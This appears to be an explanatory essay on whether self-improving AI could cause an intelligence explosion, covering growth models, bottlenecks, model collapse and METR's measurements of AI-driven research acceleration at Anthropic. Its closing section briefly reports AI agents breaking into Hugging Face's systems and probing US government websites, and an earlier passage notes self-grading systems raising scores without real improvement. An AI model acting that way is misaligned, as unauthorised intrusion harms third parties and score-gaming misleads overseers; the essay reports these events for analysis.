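This rise in effort would slightly delay Chalmers's speed explosion but not stop it. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Suppose human-level machines take over the design work, and the first doubling takes two years. The machines are now twice as fast, but the next doubling is 14% harder, so it takes 1.14 years instead of one. The one after that takes about eight months. The intervals still shrink towards zero, and they add up to 4.7 years,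 compared with 4 if each doubling took the same effort.

Progress therefore fades only if problems get harder faster than researchers get better, and for chips they did not. Difficulty rose far more steeply for the United States economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of productivity made further growth more than eight times as hard, so researchers who were only twice as productive could not keep up. The chip example also makes a speed-up look more likely than it is, because it treats design work as the only thing that chips need. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, however fast the designers work.

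### What should count as a gain in intelligence?

Thorstad's fifth reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in performance in some fields. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he asks what that could possibly mean.

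But whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on how it is measured. Players' strength in chess and Go is measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to show that most measures of AI progress have no natural scale. Walsh had made the same point against believers in the singularity, noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure its logarithm.

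An intelligence explosion depends on how much AI research a better system can do, and neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure that. Whether a machine is "twice as intelligent" also matters less than it seems, because if engineers halve the cost of running an AI researcher, its owner can run two for the same money.

Thorstad finds similar problems in the two best-known philosophical defences of an explosion. Chalmers's argument requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, Chalmers compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person, saying that a fairly small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that one example from the first years of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make,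 can't show that the pattern would hold through many rounds of improvement. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speed of a system's improvement as "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of gain. He supposed that AI doubles in capability every 18 months while people put in a constant effort, which means that recalcitrance falls as capability rises. Once the system supplies the effort itself, optimization power grows while recalcitrance keeps falling, and in his example capability reaches infinity 18 months later.

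Thorstad replies that the effort was never constant, since research on chips increased eighteenfold, and that capability did not double along with the hardware. The increase in research changes little by itself, because the calculation for chips already included it and still gave infinite growth. His argument depends on the point about capability, and on the doubt that chips, data and money could keep up.

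He is more clearly right about Bostrom's other reasons for expecting easy progress. Bostrom suggested, for example, that a system could improve quickly by absorbing the Library of Congress. AI companies have since trained language models on comparable amounts of text. The models improved enormously, but that gain does not lead to another, because training on the same text again would not help nearly as much.

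### One equation for many variables

The difficulty of ideas, the supply of chips and the skill of researchers each depend on thousands of things, which skeptics could add to their list of unknown variables. Economists reply that we may not need to know each one. Nobody can list all the meetings that spread a disease, yet an epidemic grows if each case leads to more than one new case on average, and shrinks if it leads to fewer. Economists who model self-improving AI look for a number that plays the same role.

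Most recent ones start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so twice as many people make less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

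Now let A stand for the efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people. With a fixed supply of computing power, C, the number of AI researchers that a company can run is C × A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows what happens when this product replaces L:

dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1−β) = c · A^(1+k)

Here c = δC^λ, and k = λ − β. So k is the gain from having more or better AI researchers minus the rising difficulty of ideas. If A starts at 1, the solution is

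A(t) = (1 − kct)^(−1/k)

unless k is exactly zero, in which case A grows as e^(ct). Suppose that c is 1 per year.

| | k = 0.2 | k = 0 | k = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after 1 year | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| A after 3 years | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| A after 4 years | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| A after 5 years | infinite | 148 | 32 |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 3.7 years | 6.9 years | 14.9 years |

If k is positive, growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite at year 5. If k is negative, the percentage growth rate falls every year, which is what skeptics mean by fading. But A still reaches 1,000 within 15 years at k = −0.2, so fading growth can change the world if it starts fast enough.

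In this equation, an unknown variable can turn an explosion into a slowdown only by changing k. A war that destroyed half the world's chips would halve C. If λ is 1, c would also halve and everything would take twice as long, so the equation would reach infinity in year 10 instead of year 5, but k would stay the same. A ban on AI research could hold c near zero for as long as it lasted. Many of the unknowns on the skeptic's list could therefore delay a singularity, but fewer could prevent one.

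The equation makes the simplifying assumption that AI does all the research, which was not true of any company in 2026. It also describes only growing efficiency, which has the same effect as adding researchers of the same quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

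### Can anyone measure k, and would it stay the same?

For Moore's law, β is about 0.2, so if λ is 1, k is about 0.8, well above zero. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, which makes k about −2. AI software could resemble either. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho have tried to estimate the returns to research for several kinds of software. Their estimate was slightly below the dividing line for the chess program Stockfish and above it for some other kinds of software. All such estimates are rough, partly because research effort and computing power usually grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

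A rough estimate is not good enough near the line between speeding up and diminishing returns. After one year, the three curves in the table are at 3.1, 2.7 and 2.5, and few measures of AI capability are accurate enough to tell these apart. Yet four years later, one curve is infinite and another is at 32.

Even a perfect measurement of k today would not settle the question, because k can change. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the growth of world population and found that the curve would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. It matched centuries of data, but then people began to have fewer children, and the population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. This case supports the skeptics, because a variable that the modellers had left out ended a hyperbolic trend within a decade or so.

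*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Whether growth runs to infinity depends on how A's rate of increase relates to A at every level, including levels nobody has yet reached. Strong returns over some range are evidence for an explosion and weak returns are evidence against one, but neither is proof, because slow growth can later speed up and fast growth can stop. Rising growth rates also don't prove that a curve is hyperbolic. If A's growth rate rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, and kept rising in the same way, A would grow faster than any exponential but still be finite at every date.

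A model by the AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev lets the balance shift as capability rises. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the epidemiologists' idea and defines a reproduction number for AI research:

R = χa / σ

The feedback strength a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from cycle to cycle when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. If these quantities were constant and there were no delays, k would equal χa − σ, so R would be above 1 exactly when k was above zero.

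In Burtsev's model, the fraction χ rises as AI improves, while σ rises without limit as capability approaches the maximum that current methods allow. He places AGI halfway to that maximum and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 80% of the way, then varies only the feedback strength.

| Feedback strength (a) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
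| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the other values to show different kinds of behaviour. No existing data separately identify a, χ and σ. All five cases have the same ceiling and start from the same capability, but the step from AGI to ASI takes anywhere from under six months to 72 years, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured.

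ASI also arrives much sooner in the weaker cases. At a = 0.5, R never gets near 1, yet ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. At a = 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI. The remaining wait for ASI still shrinks from 72 years to 12, so an explosion that dies out can leave a large and permanent lead.

Burtsev also finds that studying one laboratory at a time can mislead. Suppose that in each of three laboratories, a gain reproduces at a rate (R) of 0.5 through the laboratory's own research, and that each of the other two adds 0.3 through published papers, shared software and departing staff. Each laboratory's gains would die away in isolation, but together the laboratories have an R of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 1.1, so the gains amplify.

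### Chips, experiments and waiting time

In the equation for k, thinking is the only scarce input. Thorstad borrows an argument from Philippe Aghion and other economists about what happens when other inputs are scarce too. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million brilliant machines might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

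Whether self-improving AI would speed up depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Extra researchers can't run many more experiments without more computing power, but they can choose experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power could substitute for each other, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. In a second version, they assumed that useful experiments must be about as large as the leading AI models of the day. Researchers and computing power then had to grow together, and more researchers alone achieved little.

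The two versions use the same companies and give opposite answers, so the result depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large systems. Sometimes they are, and laboratories rely on this when they plan expensive training runs. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and the only way to find out is to do the large run. This is probably the skeptic's best argument against a very fast explosion, because it does not depend on any mystery about intelligence, and more intelligence would not by itself remove the need for large runs.

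Time also limits self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares it to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The howl grows in steps, though it seems to rise smoothly, because the sound takes time to reach the microphone, about a tenth of a second if the two are 30 metres apart. Self-improvement also happens in steps, and the paper calls the time each one takes a generation time. Rewriting the instructions around a model may take seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and replacing today's method of printing chips could take decades.

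A can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many steps happen before then, so the steps must shorten fast enough that their total duration is finite. If every step takes at least some minimum time, even a second, A is finite at every date, whatever the value of k. That rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, regardless of how hard ideas are to find.

It is much less reassuring about the practical sense. Suppose A starts at 2 and each generation adds the square of A's current value. The sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million, and about 10 trillion. If each generation takes six months, those five steps take two and a half years.

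More realistic limits would slow growth considerably. If each cycle multiplies capability by a fixed amount and can't get shorter, growth settles into an exponential. Burtsev likewise finds that adding researchers or money can't amplify gains faster than the development cycle allows. With an R of 2 and a six-month cycle, a gain at best doubles every six months.

Data centres and power stations take even longer to build. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, moving from AGI to ASI requires a hundred times more computing power, and the supply grows by about a quarter each year. With no spare capacity at the start, that would take around 18 years, however good the software was. If companies had already built eight times as much capacity as AGI required, a shortage of computing power would never slow the transition in his middle case, where a is 3. A fast transition is therefore easier if the world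 builds far more computing capacity than it needs before AI is good enough to use it.

### Learning without an outside check

A self-improving system also needs something to learn from. AI companies have already trained models on much of the useful text that people have written. Models can generate more, but training new models only on that output can permanently lose rare words. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain word. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences, and its successor learns only from those. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns the word, and neither does any later model in the line. Other rare words disappear in the same way.

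In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a formal version of this result. Their model fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples, draws new samples from that curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. They proved that the curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero and its centre drifts away from the true value. Language models they trained repeatedly on their own output also got worse, a problem researchers call model collapse.

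The theorem depends on discarding the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that if each generation keeps the human data and adds the new material to it, the error stays within a fixed limit in a simple model. They also found no collapse in their experiments with language models. To improve, rather than just avoid decay, the system needs some signal about which of its outputs are good.

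Across the research they survey, Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and deteriorates where it can't. A system that grades its own work may learn to raise its scores without improving the work. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying to do so can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, repeated revision improved fluency much more than accuracy.

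AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who wins. AI research falls somewhere between Go and literary translation in how clearly success can be judged. A laboratory can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, so machines can improve such methods by trial and error. But choosing which problems to study is the kind of unclear task at which Jaeger thought algorithms could not match people, and Chen and colleagues note that this choice comes before any evaluation. These results therefore rule out a machine that becomes superintelligent by reasoning alone, without experiments, but not one that runs experiments and has the computers and time they require.

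### A ceiling is not a small number

Self-improvement would also run into physical limits. Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that pushing more current through a chip eventually overheats it. Walsh adds that intelligence itself may have limits, like the apparent limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups. He sees no reason to suppose either that humans are close to such a limit or that it is far above us.

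The human brain shows that human-level thought is physically possible on about 20 watts. A 20-megawatt data centre, which is small by the standards of 2026, uses as much power as a million brains. If engineers ever matched the brain's efficiency, one such data centre could run the equivalent of a million researchers who never slept. They may never get there, and the limits of silicon chips or neural networks may stop them well short of it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists both limits, along with a lack of training data, as ceilings that an explosion could hit long before the limits of intelligence itself.

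In the paper's most plausible scenario, progress follows an S-curve. It begins at the speed of human research, accelerates as machines take over and the cycles get shorter, settles into much faster exponential growth when the cycles can't shrink any more, and finally levels off. But growth along the steep part could be enormous, and even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI progress into each year.

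Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past even though the density there is finite. Only a low ceiling would prevent that kind of singularity. Advocates usually mean a machine two or three orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. With k = 0.2 and c = 1, the equation reaches a thousandfold gain in under four years, and a ceiling at one million would hardly affect the curve before then. A ceiling would have to be below 1,000 to prevent that gain, and neither side can measure where the ceiling is.

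## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of improving AI, so people could start to compare Good's argument with data. If the feedback is strong, progress should speed up as AI improves.

### A higher level or a higher rate

If an index of AI capability goes from 100 to 110 to 120 in successive years, capability is rising at a constant 10 points a year. A tool that permanently doubled researchers' productivity might raise that rate once, to 20 points a year. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the rate, because each improvement in AI would speed up research further.

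Steady exponential growth isn't an explosion. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never suddenly becomes rich.

People who expect a strong feedback loop disagree about how large its effect would be. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, one estimate based on interviews with AI researchers is that progress could become two to 20 times faster, while Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research has suggested that capabilities could leap a thousandfold within a year. Many skeptics also expect AI to improve quickly, so we can't tell who is right from fast progress alone.

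AI companies have also been adding staff and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power that developers use to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With this growth, AI could have improved rapidly even if no AI system had helped with the research, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. The lack of a noticeable speed-up wouldn't rule it out either. Burtsev points out that a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

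### What the public tests show

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. At the slower pace, the horizon grows less than fourfold in a year, and at the faster pace, about seventeenfold.

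These figures depend heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The range for the 50% figure extended to over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

The test has also become too easy. By May 2026, METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The test therefore can't show whether the acceleration continued through 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found that a slightly earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was a little above the trend at 50% success, but well within the margin of error.

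The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Epoch AI later put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, using data up to September 2026. The rate therefore rose once and then stayed about the same, as we would expect from a single large improvement in method rather than a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger.

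Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to each of four measures of AI capability, then checks how well the curves predict data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering.

The timing also makes self-improvement an unlikely cause of that first acceleration. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came out only in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. Any evidence that AI is now accelerating its own development has to come from late 2025 onward, and much of it is internal to the companies.

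### Research inside the companies

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they don't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish about 1.35 times as fast.

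The amount of code engineers produce is also an imperfect measure of productivity. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May,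 METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample and question framing.

A controlled trial should be more reliable than a survey, but trials have become harder to run. METR had been comparing how long developers took on tasks with and without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) explained that the trial was missing tasks where developers expected AI to help most, and probably also the developers who used it most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put others off. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably too low. The surveys probably overestimate it, so the true gain may be somewhere in between, but that range is very wide.

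Whether AI can replace researchers' judgement is a separate question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model led to a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they fit the common view that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make it worthwhile.

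This gap may be narrowing. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions made by people and Claude during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison covers individual choices within a project, so it doesn't show that the model could run a research programme.

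Chen and colleagues note that they know only what the leading laboratories publish about their work on self-improvement. In nearly all the research they surveyed, people still check the results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and staff, including test scores for unreleased models. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

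METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, by that estimate AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

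That is close to what Anthropic itself had said. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the technical document published with the model, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the speed-up given in the card was 1.5 times or more. The figure in a later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

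The scores of the later internal models make it harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress has otherwise not changed, which, as thezvi explains, someone could argue from the released models alone. But outsiders can't check those scores by testing the models themselves, as they can with released ones.

The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The tasks have answers that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. But the estimate could turn out too low if AI takes over more kinds of research.

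Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

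Another possible cause is increased spending on computing power. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions skeptics who pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's conclusion about training compute only partly addresses their point, because most computing power does not go into the final training of a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments.

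People at Anthropic still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. METR saw some signs that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in its conclusion about obstacles because it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. Anthropic has since warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition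 of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

Given this evidence, it is hard to argue that AI contributes nothing to its own progress. But a doubled rate could be another one-time increase, like the one in 2024. We would need to see the rate keep rising to identify a feedback loop, and METR's data cover only about a year since the change.

### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include two METR researchers, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without any increase in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

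r × s × 6.5 > 1

Here r, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of ability requires) divided by the growth rate of research effort, and s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The 6.5 comes from data on how scores rise with computing power, and means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

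They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency has required twice the research effort to keep progress at the same pace. For the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 extra points must therefore make AI useful enough to double the research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

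Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. They compare this with early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero and the best Claude model scored 16 points less than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

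The conclusion is sensitive to r. Their figure of threefold growth in efficiency covers only the first stage of training, and they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, below the 9% they found. However, the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research effort may have grown faster than they assumed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but we can't yet use it to determine whether AI is above or below the threshold.

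In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a gap of less than a factor of two. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes Naam's reasons, which include OpenAI data showing that AI could automate only short stretches of research, and the lack of any visible acceleration. METR's report has weakened the second reason, at least for one company. The first still stands, though it describes only what AI could do at the time.

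Noahpinion also describes an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. That is a sign of diminishing returns, though a strong enough feedback loop could still outpace them. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums to producing major results in three years. He expects the same combination of persistence and skill to succeed in AI research. The comparison is weakest for ideas that only a large training run can test.

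Even a self-sustaining loop might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. They also expect some growth spurts to run out. For example, if software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip, however capable the AI optimizing it.

Forecasters did not expect even the acceleration that METR found. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029 at 20%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 8%. A doubling at one company is a reason to be less confident that the feedback loop will stay weak, though it doesn't meet the threshold in that forecast.

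### Has the singularity begun?

Some leaders of AI companies have said that the singularity has already started. On 4 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X, "We have entered the Singularity". He was replying to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said he had completed more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Holz was describing his own productivity, and neither post gave evidence that AI research was accelerating.

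Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". But he said that life had changed much less than people might have expected, and that the singularity would happen bit by bit. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", distinguishing it from a system that updates its own code without help.

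People also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, but his best-known statement is a forecast. In May 2026 he estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He did not say that any system could already do this. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* quotes him as saying that what sounds like a fanciful story "may instead be a real trend".

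Whether Musk and Altman are right depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. If it includes people using AI to build better AI, it has begun. Hyperdimensional calls this weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to its own production. Iron tools used to mine iron ore would also meet that definition. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense has not begun, because people still choose the research directions and no machine surpasses them at the whole job of designing AI.

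Current change also doesn't meet the usual definition of the singularity, which is change so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. In a survey of more than 5,000 business executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns gives no reason to single out 2026, since the process it describes would have been under way in every earlier year too.

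### Pauses, shortages and human choice

Forecasts that extend past trends mostly leave out developers' decisions, some of which interrupted AI development in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

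These events partly support the objection from unknown variables, because no forecast based on benchmark scores or research returns included a month in which AI agents attacked another company and their developers stopped to improve security. The agents' capability contributed to the delay, since weaker agents could not have done as much damage. More capable systems may therefore lead to more interruptions, which would slow the feedback loop.

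Pauses have had little effect on AI development so far. A two-week pause removes about 4% of a year's work, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled over a period that included its own pauses. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. METR's researchers were working inside Anthropic at the time to measure the acceleration.

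Supply shortages could have a longer effect. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a lack of electricity or capital may limit the growth of computing power. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and such cancellations totalled $85 billion over three years. Limits on computing power matter even if algorithms keep improving, because some improvements bring their full benefit only in very large training runs.

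Money is also limited. A company that spent $20 billion on research in one year and tripled its spending every year would reach almost $5 trillion five years later, about a sixth of the yearly output of the United States. AI companies also depend heavily on investors, who are counting on profits that may not arrive. If investors lost confidence, spending could fall within months, however capable the models were. But success can bring in more money, and rising revenue already pays for more chips. This loop could speed up progress even if AI were of little use in research.

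Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who wrote *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), argues that technology does not develop by itself, because people make it and remain responsible for what they make. Events in 2026 support his view, since particular people decided to start training runs, stop them, hide evidence and sell shares. His argument is a strong objection to calling a singularity inevitable, but a weaker reason to think one unlikely, because people can also choose to build it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
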